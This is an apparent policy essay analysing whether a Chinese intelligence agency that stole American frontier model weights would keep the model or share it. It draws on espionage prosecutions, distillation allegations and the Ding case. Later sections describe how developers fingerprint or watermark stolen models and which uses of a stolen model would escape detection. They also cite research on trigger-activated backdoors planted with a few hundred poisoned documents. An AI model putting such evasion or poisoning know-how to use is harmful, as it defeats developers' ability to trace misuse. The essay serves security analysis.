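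Su received a 46-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. He admitted acting for profit but denied making any money.

The military officers in this case reported on one American program to military intelligence but tried to sell another program's secrets to industry. In another case, in 2025, prosecutors accused Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai of a hacking campaign going back to 2011. CyberInsider reports that data brokers in China later sold what they stole. The final customers could have been almost anyone, including several government agencies.

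### Thefts that stop at the spy agency

The APT10 hackers stole far more than Su did, but prosecutors did not name any company that benefited. The hackers worked for a firm in Tianjin and acted with the city's MSS branch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that they took hundreds of gigabytes of data in a campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The victims included seven aviation, space or satellite companies and two NASA centers. A senior official said that the group had given China's intelligence service access to sensitive business information, but the account does not trace it any further.

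This is hard to interpret. The MSS may have passed the satellite designs to a state-owned company without the Americans finding out, or the Americans may have known and kept quiet to protect a source. But the hackers also took data with no obvious industrial use, including the names, Social Security numbers and other details of more than 100,000 Navy personnel. A spy agency could use those records to identify and recruit people.

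Xu Zewei's case is similar. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and the U.S. Department of Justice said that MSS officers in Shanghai had directed his hacking in 2020 and 2021. The department later announced that he had appeared in a Houston court in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others targeted American universities and scientists working on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests, and The Record reports that they reported to officers in the MSS's Shanghai branch. Chinese vaccine makers would have been natural recipients of the research. So would a government that wanted to know how the American effort was going, though the MSS could have met that need with a report.

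In 2024, prosecutors described another hacking group, APT31, as serving the MSS's own aims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* lists those aims as repression of critics abroad, economic espionage and foreign intelligence. Only the economic espionage would normally need a recipient outside the government.

### What the prosecutions leave out

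The eleven cases are a poor sample of Chinese espionage, because prosecutors choose cases they can prove. The evidence included contracts in Liew's case, turbines in Massachusetts in Sinovel's and emails in Su's. The FBI would find very little evidence if an MSS analyst in Tianjin read a stolen file and then locked it in a safe.

American law also affects how much the public learns about recipients. The economic espionage statute requires prosecutors to show that a defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls, but not that the beneficiary received anything. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that the government ordered the theft, an appeals court held in the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE engineer convicted of conspiring to steal turbine technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer's Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands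 Appeal* (2024). Ordinary hacking charges don't require a foreign beneficiary. Prosecutors named 2PLA and Qingan partly because proving that Su meant to help them would lengthen his sentence.

US officials also had a political reason to choose commercial cases. The United States spies on foreign governments itself, so its officials complain most about theft that helps companies, and a theft that served only Chinese intelligence would have made a weaker example. When the United States announced the Unit 61398 charges, the head of the FBI accused China of using cyber espionage to help its state-owned industries.

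Most of the thefts that the MSS or the PLA ran without a broker appear to have been for industry, but even a modest bias in which thefts lead to public charges would be enough to reverse that pattern. There are six such cases, and four point to industry, which might suggest that two-thirds of what these services steal is meant for companies. If a theft with a commercial customer were five times as likely to lead to public charges, each of the other two cases would stand for five thefts, so ten out of fourteen, or 71 percent, would have no commercial customer. The factor of five is made up, and six cases are too few to measure anything.

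Some indictments also rely on circumstantial evidence of a customer. In one marine technology case, the U.S. Department of Justice cited China's five-year plans, which assigned ministries and state-owned firms to develop the industry. Such plans show that somebody in China probably wanted the technology, but not who received it, and they cover so many industries that prosecutors could cite them in almost any case.

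China rejects the accusations. After the Unit 61398 indictment, it summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). A foreign ministry spokesman called the airliner engine charges "purely groundless and fabricated" (Fortune, 2018). President Biden granted Xu Yanjun clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange (Washington Examiner, *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*). China said, without naming them, that at least three of the people it got back had been held for "political purposes" (Fortune, 2024).

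A government would deny these charges whether or not they were true, so the denials are weak evidence. A stronger reason for caution is that seven of the eleven cases have not led to a trial, though Su Bin pleaded guilty in one of them. The failed prosecutions of Jinhua and Pangang show that prosecutors cannot always prove their charges in court. The detailed account of Xu Yanjun's engineers deserves more confidence than the claim that the Hainan hackers served state-owned firms.

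Critics have also attacked how the Justice Department chose its targets. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritize Chinese economic espionage and related crimes. In many of the resulting cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding ties to China rather than of stealing anything, and some of the cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT a few months later. Civil rights groups and scientists argued that the program encouraged racial profiling and scared researchers away from legitimate work. When the department ended it in February 2022, the official in charge said the program had helped create a harmful perception of bias, but he denied that bias had driven the prosecutions.

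This criticism is serious but doesn't undermine most of the table. The Pangang, Sinovel, Su Bin and Unit 61398 cases began years before the initiative, and both Jiangsu cases became public shortly before it. The professors' cases had little to do with who receives stolen technology. The initiative may still have rewarded prosecutors for presenting private thefts as services to the Chinese state. That is a reason to trust contracts and emails more than general statements about who benefited.

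### When spies can use what they steal

Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, had no use for a fan blade, just as a KGB officer had no use for a chip tester. His service gave up little by passing the technology to industry, so we would expect industry to receive the technology in these cases even if the spy agency put its own interests first.

The MSS would have its own uses for a frontier model, as it does for two kinds of stolen or secret material in these cases. One is personal data, such as the Navy records, which no prosecutor has described the MSS passing to a company. The other is the hackers' own malware, which is more like a model because it can be copied for free and makes hackers more effective.

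Some of that software did reach outsiders, though not industry. Zhang Zhang-Gui, one of the hackers in the airliner engine case, allegedly gave a friend malware that the Jiangsu group had been using. The friend then attacked a technology company in San Diego for more than a year and a half, for the two men's own criminal purposes. Hackers who worked with the MSS in Guangdong also attacked victims for personal profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. If hackers like these stole a model, their friends might have a copy before any state-owned company did.

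This suggests that an intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably run it first and think about industry afterwards. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a few cases and on what spies could do rather than what prosecutors have seen them do. A company that had asked for the model, as the aviation engineers asked for fan blades, would still have a claim on it. The service could give the company a copy and keep its own, or it could run the model for the company, in an arrangement like Unit 61398's with the steel company.

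The insider cases suggest that a company could be the operator instead. Sinovel got AMSC's code from an engineer it had recruited, without needing a spy agency. The January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets shows that insiders at American AI developers are a real risk. A Chinese AI company that recruited someone with access to an American developer's weights could be running the model before the MSS knew about it. The company would have the weights, chips and engineers, and the MSS would have to ask it for a copy.

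## Who has used the American AI technology taken so far?

Ding stole documents about Google's computers. Chinese AI companies have been copying the abilities of American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Neither case involved a frontier model's weights, but they are the closest public examples of someone in China obtaining American AI technology and deciding how to use it.

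### Six companies and the models they copied

In September 2026, three American agencies issued a joint warning accusing six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies handle signals intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing, respectively. They allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The table shows which models they say each company copied. Claude is Anthropic's family of models, GPT is OpenAI's, Gemini is Google's and Grok is xAI's.

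| Company | When | American models | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics, with some of the data going into Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation for its Qwen models |
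| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Training data for its own models |

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies went through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also checked the answers for signs of tampering, because altering answers is one of the defenses the agencies recommend to American developers.

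Each company collected the answers, trained its own model on them, ran that model and sold access to it, so no spy service had to hand anything over. The agencies write that this happened "Likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. They might be withholding evidence of an order to protect a source, but they had strong reason to publish such evidence if they could.

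The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 should be treated with caution, because it includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but R1 came out in January 2025, too early to have been distilled from either American model.

The main accusation is better supported, because the American developers had already made it and can see their own customers' requests. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes President Trump's agenda, summarized their reports for a House committee in April. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he writes that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million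 of them. OpenAI told the same committee that it had seen signs of distillation by several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and that some attacks came from Russia. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the companies OpenAI and Anthropic named included DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies and want the government's help against them. The agencies probably relied on the developers' records too, so their warning is not fully independent confirmation. Mahmood also points out that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than the account records, because by then the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers, and any model trained on them might have done the same.

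The Chinese government rejects all of this. In April, when the State Department sent a cable warning other governments about distillation, the Chinese embassy told Reuters that the allegations were "groundless". The US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distill American models. Egypt Independent reported that the embassy has called American claims about distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. A foreign ministry spokeswoman credited the industry's progress to self-reliance. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused the United States of sanctioning Chinese companies on "various fabricated grounds".

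### The Google engineer's two start-ups

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

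Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies the two Chinese companies he had in mind as Rongshu, which offered to make him its chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, which he founded in 2023 while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

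The Chinese state appears late in Ding's case, as a possible customer. In the fall of 2023, after he finished uploading the files, Ding applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. He promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors said he also meant to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

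In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would. The judge let the trade secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

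Timing was a large part of the problem with the espionage case. Prosecutors argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to partner with the Chinese government as early as May 2022. Their evidence of his interest in state bodies came from more than a year later, and Chhabria said they had never linked it to the uploads. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling, in which he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He found that Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

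*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. All five are companies or investment vehicles, so the sanctions targeted businesses rather than a ministry or a spy service.

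It isn't clear that anyone in China has used Google's files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has a motive to make that claim, but prosecutors did not describe a finished supercomputer either.

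### Is this one state campaign?

Mahmood groups the distillation with Ding's theft. In his testimony, he described an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to extract American AI technology. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief his institute published the same day, Mahmood (2026) goes further and says that the companies had the support of the Communist Party's national security apparatus. The institute is an advocacy group, and in both documents he asks Congress to act, but some of his arguments are good.

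China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but all its organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Its government therefore has an obvious motive to help companies copy American AI. It can also control those companies. Mahmood cites reports that it subsidizes up to half the power costs of large AI data centers and that it made DeepSeek researchers hand in their passports. With that much control over DeepSeek, it could probably have stopped the distillation if it had objected. Chinese law also requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, so a company or engineer who began copying independently might later have to work with the state.

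State hackers may also be interested in AI developers. Mahmood points to a Chinese cyber-espionage group that OpenAI caught sending deceptive emails to its employees. He also repeats a claim, from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. If true, this would matter more than anything else in this dispute. But he doesn't name a stolen model or a thief, and the insiders' belief doesn't confirm that a theft happened, though some of them may know of incidents that their employers kept quiet.

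Other parts of Mahmood's case are weaker. He observes that the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, and argues that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But companies that learned from published research might also trail by a fairly steady interval. Even if distillation does explain the gap, that wouldn't show who told the companies to do it.

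His account of Ding has a more serious problem. The testimony says that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers "sparked" the thefts, but the source it cites, the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, doesn't mention any intelligence officers. Mahmood was writing four months before the acquittal, so he couldn't have known how the judge would rule.

Mahmood also writes in the brief that if China nationalized its AI industry, researchers could tell the intelligence services what to collect and "shop" for the insights they needed, roughly as Soviet ministries did through the VPK. He presents this closer cooperation as a possibility, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies and spies are already running a coordinated campaign.

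The companies had plenty of commercial reasons to distill American models. The agencies themselves say that distillation made models faster and cheaper to develop, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Alibaba wanted better customer service dialogue, which has little to do with national security. MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to write its own software, and tried to trick the tool into acting as a MiniMax product. The six companies also copied many of the same models separately, whereas a government running the campaign could have saved money by having one company collect the answers and share them.

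Defenders of the companies can add that distillation is normal in AI research. The agencies call it "legitimate and useful", and their list for Moonshot includes a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download for free. Using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around a developer's restrictions is not normal research, but it does look like something a company would do for its own benefit.

Ding's theft also looks more like private business than espionage. When prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, the U.S. attorney said he was working "to enrich himself and two companies", according to the U.S. Justice Department. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which doesn't sound like the work of the MSS. Even if the espionage conviction had stood, it would not have shown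 that the state gave Ding an assignment, because the law doesn't require one. Chhabria confirmed this in an earlier ruling, Courthouse News reported.

The public evidence therefore fits companies and an entrepreneur acting for profit, under a government that probably knew about the distillation and did not mind. It doesn't rule out secret orders. Ding's acquittal shows only that prosecutors could not prove he intended to benefit the state, and a well-run intelligence operation would leave less evidence than he did.

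### Why stealing weights is different

Distillation requires only paid access, and the company can openly call the resulting model its own. Moonshot could publish Kimi K3 under its own name for anyone to download, whereas it would have to hide Anthropic's weights if it had them. The six companies didn't need anything from a spy service, nor did any spy service have a copy it could keep from them.

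Distillation also works only while the developer sells access. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, a company without the weights could not get new answers from it, however many accounts it had. Models that developers keep for themselves cannot be distilled, so a company that wanted one would need someone to steal it.

Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably take a state service, since the leading developers can keep out most criminals and guard weights more closely than documents. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's head of security, who said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file". An insider could still steal the weights for a company, but this would probably be harder than what Ding did at Google. He took documents that many engineers needed for their work, and he could move them through a notes application. A model the size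 of DeepSeek V4 takes up 1,600 gigabytes, and far fewer people have a reason to handle it.

Even if an insider like Ding stole the weights, his start-up might not be able to use them. Zhisuan had seed money and a plan for a supercomputer but did not have one. It would have needed a partner with chips and engineers, perhaps a large technology company or one of the state entities that Ding hoped to work with. The insider would then lose much of his control over who ran the model.

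A spy service that stole the weights would have to choose whether to keep them or pass them on. The six companies never faced that choice, so their behavior is weak evidence about what the service would do. It does show that the service would easily find customers, because at least six companies want what American models can do and already know how to turn a model's answers into training data.

This suggests a compromise in which the service would keep the weights and run the model while a company distilled it. The company would have better access than it has now, since nobody could ban its accounts or tamper with the answers. It could also see all of the model's reasoning, which Chinese companies now need special techniques to extract.

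The computing power needed would be modest. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would total 32 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 each, which is a guess. At the slower rate used earlier, 222 tokens a second per chip, 225 chips could produce that many in about a week. The two servers that hold a single copy of the model would take about three and a half months.

The company could then release the result as its own work, as it does with distilled models today. The service would still have to tell some of the company's engineers part of the secret, because they would probably guess where the answers came from.

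## Why might a spy agency refuse to share a stolen model?

A spy agency might keep a stolen model to itself so that fewer people know about the theft. Each engineer who knew could reveal it by talking, defecting or having their computer hacked.

If the developer learned of the theft, it would search its network for the intruders and lock them out. The stolen copy would still work but would soon be out of date, and the agency would have trouble stealing the next model. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only "one chance" before AI companies tighten their security, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. The victim's government might also retaliate with sanctions or with hacking of its own.

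The agency could have selfish reasons too. If only the MSS had the model, the army and the ministries would have to go to the MSS for answers, and the agency could ask the leadership for more money and chips to serve them. It would lose much of that influence once the army had its own copy.

### Value against risk

Suppose the agency wants to do what is best for the state. It should share the model if

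V > (p₁ − p₀) × C

V is the value that sharing adds, p₀ is the probability of exposure if the agency keeps the model, p₁ is the probability if it shares, and C is the cost of exposure. V includes only what the recipients couldn't already do with a free model.

As an invented example, suppose that sharing the model adds 40 units of value but raises the risk of exposure from 10 to 30 percent, and that exposure would mean a loss of 150 units. Sharing then raises the expected loss by 0.2 × 150 = 30 units, which is less than the 40 gained, so the agency should share. If exposure would mean a loss of 250 units, sharing raises the expected loss by 50, and the agency should keep the model to itself. The gain and the added expected loss are equal when exposure would mean a loss of 200 units.

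No agency could estimate these numbers well, but the rule helps show what would change the decision. For example, if the developer already knows who stole the model, sharing it can't add much to the probability of exposure, so even a small benefit would justify sharing.

The agency's own gains and losses may also differ from the state's. Suppose it gets credit for only a quarter of the added value, because other organizations do the work, but bears half the loss from exposure, because it loses its access and takes the blame. In the first example, it would gain 10 from sharing and lose 15. It would keep the model to itself, even though sharing would have left the state as a whole better off by 10.

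### How a developer could recognize its own model

The risk of exposure depends heavily on how the recipient uses the model. A public product is the riskiest use because the model's original developer can sign up as a customer and send it unlimited questions.

A developer can use a secret trigger phrase to check whether a model is its own, but only if it trained the phrase into the model before the theft. Researchers have also worked on recognizing a model from its ordinary behavior, which they call fingerprinting. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, describe a method that needs only the suspicious model's answers. The developer runs each answer through its own model and a few unrelated public models, and records the probability each one assigns to every token. A small program trained on such records then predicts whether the suspicious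 model is closer to the developer's model than to the others.

Yang and colleagues tested this on copies they had disguised, for example by retraining or compressing them. For three reasoning models, the method identified 89 to 93 percent of the copies while wrongly flagging 3 percent of unrelated models. The other methods that worked from answers alone identified 33 to 76 percent. Results for ordinary chat models varied more, from 54 to 100 percent. All the models were far smaller than a frontier model, so the figures are only a rough guide. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese company Ant Group, so Chinese engineers should know that a stolen model's answers could give it away.

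A false alarm rate of 3 percent is high if a developer has many services to check. Suppose it tests 100 innocent services and one that runs its stolen model. It should expect about three false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so each alarm would have less than a one in four chance of being right. An alarm that unreliable wouldn't convince a court, but it would give the developer good reason to search its own network for intruders, which might be enough to end the agency's access.

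Publishing the weights would be riskier still, because comparing two models' weights is a more reliable way to detect copying than comparing their answers, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In July 2025, days after Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro, an anonymous author accused the company of basing the model on Alibaba's Qwen. The author had found a correlation of 0.927 between parts of the two models, and had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's AI lab said it had developed the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusation may have been wrong, but a company running stolen weights would not want that kind of attention.

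Customers can notice that one model resembles another without any special method. After users spotted references to Kimi in Composer 2, the American company Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Users found these traces even though, according to Cursor, its own training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing behind the final model.

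A developer may be able to identify its stolen model from text alone, without access to the service. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to put a hidden mark in the weights. The developer picks a secret list of words and trains a few of the model's experts to favor them slightly. If it later finds a suspicious text, it runs the text through its own copy of the model to see where those experts would have been active, then checks whether words from the list appear too often there. The method caught 92.5 percent of marked text on average, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In one model, the three marked experts were hidden among 1,020 candidates, so a thief would have trouble finding them.

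It isn't publicly known whether any frontier developer marks its weights in this way. If one does, a recipient could expose the theft just by publishing propaganda or code that the model wrote.

Using a stolen model in secret is much safer than selling it. In July 2026, hackers used up to eight AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromising at least 85 accounts. Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models*, an opinion piece on Chinese cyberattacks, that the Israeli security firm that investigated could not determine which model the hackers had used. An agency that stole a model for hacking could therefore use it heavily with little added risk, but sharing it with a company that wanted to sell it would be riskier.

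### Britain's codebreakers and China's software flaws

Spy services have long had to decide how widely to share something they can use repeatedly. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages encrypted with Enigma machines. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra and tightly restricted who could see it. Special liaison units at military headquarters received the messages, showed them to the few officers cleared to read them, and then destroyed them. Commanders were not supposed to act on Ultra alone if that could reveal the source. Before attacking a supply convoy that Ultra had located, for instance, the British would send out a plane so that the crews would think the plane had found them.

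Britain shared what its codebreakers learned but not the means of learning it. It also hid the source from most of those who benefited, as Kurchatov did with the atomic papers. Around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by early 1945, and the Germans never found out about the codebreaking. The Soviets did, because John Cairncross, who worked there, passed them decrypted messages. A large staff can apparently keep a secret from an enemy for years, but it also gives other spies more people to recruit.

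An agency would probably be less secretive about a stolen model than the Allies were about Ultra, the intelligence they got from decrypted German messages. If the Germans had learned of Ultra, they could have changed their machines so that the Allies could no longer read the messages, whereas a stolen model would keep working after its developer found out.

Secret software flaws are a closer comparison for China. Hackers use them to break into computers, but the flaws stop working once the software's maker fixes them. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), compares them to raspberries because "they go bad fast".

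A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 requires companies doing business in the country to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. The ministry must then pass the reports to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national center for responding to computer emergencies. The center shares its database of flaws with partner organizations, including the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security (MSS) bureau, a company that has worked for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and a research center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A flaw that an engineer finds in a factory's control system could therefore reach spies and soldiers through the ministry and CNCERT/CC.

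The MSS also gets flaws more directly, through its own database, to which 151 security companies have to contribute. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

Much less seems to come out of the MSS. A 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future found that the MSS had probably passed serious software flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. If someone else made one of these flaws public, the MSS would publish it too, which fits the rule above because a flaw that everyone knows about is no longer worth hiding. The MSS later removed old records from its website. The analysis is the best evidence in this section about how the MSS would treat a stolen model, because it concerns the same organization and a tool that its hackers could use themselves. However, the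 evidence is statistical, and the MSS has not confirmed it.

The reporting rule shows that the Chinese government can force organizations to share. But it applies to companies and the industry ministry, and most of the information moves toward the security services. As Cary and Del Rosso describe it, the rule doesn't require the MSS to hand over what its own hackers have found.

### A contractor with 43 customers

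A hacking contractor has the opposite incentive from a spy agency, because it makes more money by selling the same thing to more customers. The best-known Chinese example is i-Soon, a Shanghai company that at times had over 100 employees. According to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, it worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police in 31 provinces and cities. It charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if the customer wanted help analyzing the contents. It hacked some targets on a bureau's orders and others on its own initiative before looking for a buyer.

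The company also sold software that let officers break into Gmail, Outlook and other accounts themselves, and trained police to hack. A contractor like this could build a stolen model into its products or sell access to dozens of bureaus, perhaps without any of them knowing that the others had it.

But in February 2024, someone published i-Soon's internal chats, contracts and product descriptions online. American prosecutors made their charges public in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives*.

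The number of customers matters as much as how careful each one is, because even fairly careful users can together create a large risk of exposure. If each of 43 bureaus had a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of exposing a stolen model, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35 percent.

The government may accept this because contractors also make exposure less damaging. The FBI (2025) says they give the government "a layer of plausible deniability". If a developer traced its stolen model to a company in Chengdu, Beijing could call the theft a private crime.

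### Rivals within one government

Besides its disagreement with the state, the agency also has rivals. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government's actions often result from bargaining among officials who see the problem differently and defend their own organizations. He called this the governmental politics model, though it is better known as bureaucratic politics.

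One episode in the book resembles the problem of a stolen model. In October 1962, American officials wanted a spy plane to photograph western Cuba, where they suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. Everyone involved agreed that the flight was important, but the CIA and the Air Force fought over who should control it. The CIA had the planes, and the Air Force wanted its own pilots to fly them. The argument contributed to a ten-day delay between the decision and the flight that found the missiles.

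In China, the MSS, the PLA and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, could each make a good case for controlling a stolen model. The MSS might argue that it stole the model, the PLA might say that weapons matter most, and the police might say that they have the most data to analyze.

Some evidence suggests friction between Chinese agencies, although none of it concerns AI. i-Soon's customers "sometimes operate independently of one another", according to the indictment, and the company would have had less reason to court so many of them if they had pooled what they bought. The 2021 reporting rule also appears to have put government databases in competition. After it took effect, the CNCERT/CC database published fewer flaws, and the number in its section on industrial control systems fell from a few hundred a year to ten in 2022. The industry ministry gave its own database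 a new labeling system. Cary and Del Rosso think it did so because using an existing system would have meant involving another organization.

But the rival services share contractors. Lee reports that in August 2026, American authorities seized the internet domains of a hacking group whose parent company in Nanjing worked for both the MSS and the PLA. If such a company stole a model for one client, the other might hear about it.

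Critics of Allison's model of bureaucratic bargaining point out that the officials who bargain are not equals. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that an American president chooses the senior officials and can overrule them, so he is responsible for what they do. This criticism is stronger for China, where the Party leadership can remove a minister or merge two agencies without persuading a legislature. Rivalry between the MSS and the PLA could therefore delay sharing, but probably couldn't prevent it if the leadership insisted.

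### What would make an agency share

The leadership can order an agency to share a stolen model only if it knows the model exists. An agency might hide the theft for a while, but it would get no credit for it. To win a larger budget, it would have to tell the leaders what it had, and they might then order it to give the army a copy. The agency is therefore unlikely to keep the model secret from the rest of the government forever, unless the model is useful only for a narrow task such as codebreaking.

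A shortage of chips could have the same effect. An agency that needed ten thousand chips would probably have to borrow them, and their owner would want to know what they were for.

An agency also has a reason to share early, because by the time it feels safe to share, better free models may have ended demand for the stolen one. In the first example, the value of sharing was 40 and the harm from the added risk was 30. If better free models cut that value to 20 within six months, and nothing else changed, sharing would no longer be worthwhile.

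Free models are already useful to hackers. Lee cites a Taiwanese security firm's finding that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malware. An agency under pressure to share a stolen model could tell its colleagues to use free models instead. That excuse would be less convincing if the stolen model were far more capable than the free ones.

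### Why a company might not want the model

A company might be reluctant to accept a stolen model from the agency because using it could put the company on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organizations that suppliers need a license to sell American technology to. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the US government almost added DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. If officials were already considering this in June 2026, evidence that a company was running OpenAI's stolen weights might well persuade them.

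How much this would hurt depends on the company. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad, and its shares trade in New York. If it hid a stolen model from its investors, it could face lawsuits as well as sanctions. A company with Chinese customers and Huawei chips would have less to lose. The six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused of distillation might reason that the United States already treats them as thieves. But receiving stolen property from a spy agency is much more serious than breaking a developer's terms of use.

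The company might also distrust the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss hidden behaviors that appear only when a model encounters a certain trigger. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne were worried about foreign attacks on American models, but a developer could plant a hidden behavior in its own model far more easily, since it controls all the training data. A Chinese company that let a stolen model write its software might be installing flaws that the developer had prepared for thieves.

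A company would find it difficult to refuse outright. In 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). A state that punishes a company for sharing information slowly could presumably also punish one for turning down a secret project. The company could still stall, for example by assigning engineers it could easily spare.

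### Sharing without giving up the file

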